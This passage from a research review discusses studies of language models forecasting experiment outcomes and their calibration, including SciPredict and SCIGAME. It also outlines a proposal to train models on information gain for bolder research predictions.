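The study had no human forecasters, but a crude baseline is to assume that every change did what its proposer intended, which was true roughly three quarters of the time. The models didn't know what the proposer intended. Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat that baseline, but the other models were close to it or below it. Performance also varied by task. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

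Each change ran only once, so some of the apparent forecasting error may be noise in the results. The models also gave single numbers rather than probabilities, so their confidence is unknown. Asking for a range would have let the researchers use the interval score.

Other forecasting studies have found errors in both directions. Bansal and colleagues cite one in which language models hedged towards 50% on yes/no questions, and another in which they overestimated the effects in social science experiments.

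Records of past experiments may help more than extra reasoning. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on more than 2,600 AI experiments, adding research knowledge could improve a model's ranking of proposed changes more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had models predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Showing the models related runs cut their error on loss curves by 39%, while access to tools helped little.

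### Confidence in the natural sciences

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) built 405 prediction tasks from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Each task describes an experiment, and the forecaster predicts its outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a written answer or a number. The 15 models, which couldn't search the web, were right between 14% and 26% of the time. Human experts were right about 20% of the time.

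Those figures are not far above guessing. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options make up 40% of the tasks. If each has one correct option, someone who guessed on these and got everything else wrong would score 10–13% overall.

The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could predict a result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the tasks they rated least feasible to predict, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their feasibility ratings, even when they reported high confidence. They were overclaiming, but lowering their confidence to about 20% on every task would calibrate their forecasts without making them useful.

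The experts' ratings also predicted which tasks the models would get right. Researchers could therefore ask a specialist whether a result is predictable before relying on a model's forecast, though this takes some of the time the model was supposed to save.

Extra background information chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points but left their confidence roughly the same. When the models wrote their own background information, their accuracy usually fell.

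The study tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than those in the machine-learning study. Its models also rated their confidence on a five-point scale and got no reward for accurate ratings. Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment suggests that training can correct this kind of overconfidence, at least on one narrow type of question.

### When explanations and predictions disagree

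A model can also give a good explanation but predict badly. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately in *SCIGAME*. They turned 44 families of scientific relations, 24 of them from recent papers, into simulated experiments. They also made an altered version of each relation, so a model couldn't succeed just by remembering the original law. The model had to submit a formula and an explanation of how the inputs affected the result.

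The prediction score compares the formula's output with the simulator's on new inputs and equals

1 / (1 + average error)

where errors are measured in multiples of a permitted tolerance. For the explanation score, GPT-6 Astra judged whether the explanation described the effects correctly, drew a valid consequence and stayed within the evidence.

The two scores agree only loosely. They conflict most clearly for GPT-5.6 Terra on altered versions of relations from recent papers, when the model is given no candidate formulas to choose from.

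| How GPT-5.6 Terra got its evidence | Prediction score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Four experiments chosen in advance | 0.426 | 0.635 |
| Experiments it chose itself | 0.060 | 0.815 |

Letting the model choose its own experiments made its explanations look better but its predictions much worse. Models can also rank differently on the two scores. With four fixed experiments on the same relations, DeepSeek-V4 Flash had about twice the prediction score of K2-Horizon (0.378 against 0.176) but a lower explanation score (0.564 against 0.729).

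Part of the gap may exist because the scores measure different things. An explanation can correctly state that one quantity rises with another while the formula gets the rate of increase badly wrong. Even so, rewarding GPT-5.6 Terra for its explanation score would have encouraged the approach that predicted worse.

The explanation scores deserve some caution, because GPT-6 Astra was also one of the competing models. Zhao and colleagues also did not test whether another reader could make good predictions from the explanations, as a simulator would. The simulated experiments had no measurement noise, so the models never had to report uncertainty about a result.

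### Would information gain make research predictions bolder?

None of these studies trained a model on information gain for research predictions. If the question is fixed, doing so would have the same effect as training on the log score. The baseline's log score is the same for all eight answers in a group, so it cancels out when the training method subtracts the group's average.

Rewarding a model for information gain differs from rewarding it with the log score only when the model chooses what to predict, because the log score then favours easy questions. No one has tested whether training on information gain would lead a model to make bolder research predictions that also come true.

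Some recent work comes close. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to propose machine-learning experiments, but the reward is the improvement that a second model expects from each experiment. Agarwal and colleagues reward surprising results, but only to guide a search. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) is a pre-registered study on two machine-learning benchmarks. The result in its title is close to the one sought, but the study selects good hypotheses rather than training a model to produce them.

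The number of experiments needed is one likely reason for the gap. Turtel and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question. All eight answers to a question were scored against the same outcome. If the model had proposed a different experiment in each answer, the same run would have needed up to 51,200 experiments.

Using a second model to predict the results avoids this problem, but it can't reward a correct prediction to which the second model assigns a low probability. The agent would learn to match the second model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

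A cheaper test could use experiments that laboratories have already run. The agent would choose experiments from a catalogue without seeing the results, give probabilities for their outcomes, and be rewarded for its information gain over a baseline with access to the same records. Researchers could compare it with an agent trained on the log score, using a separate part of the catalogue, to see whether it departed from the baseline more often and was still calibrated when it did. This test wouldn't show whether the agent could think of worthwhile new experiments.
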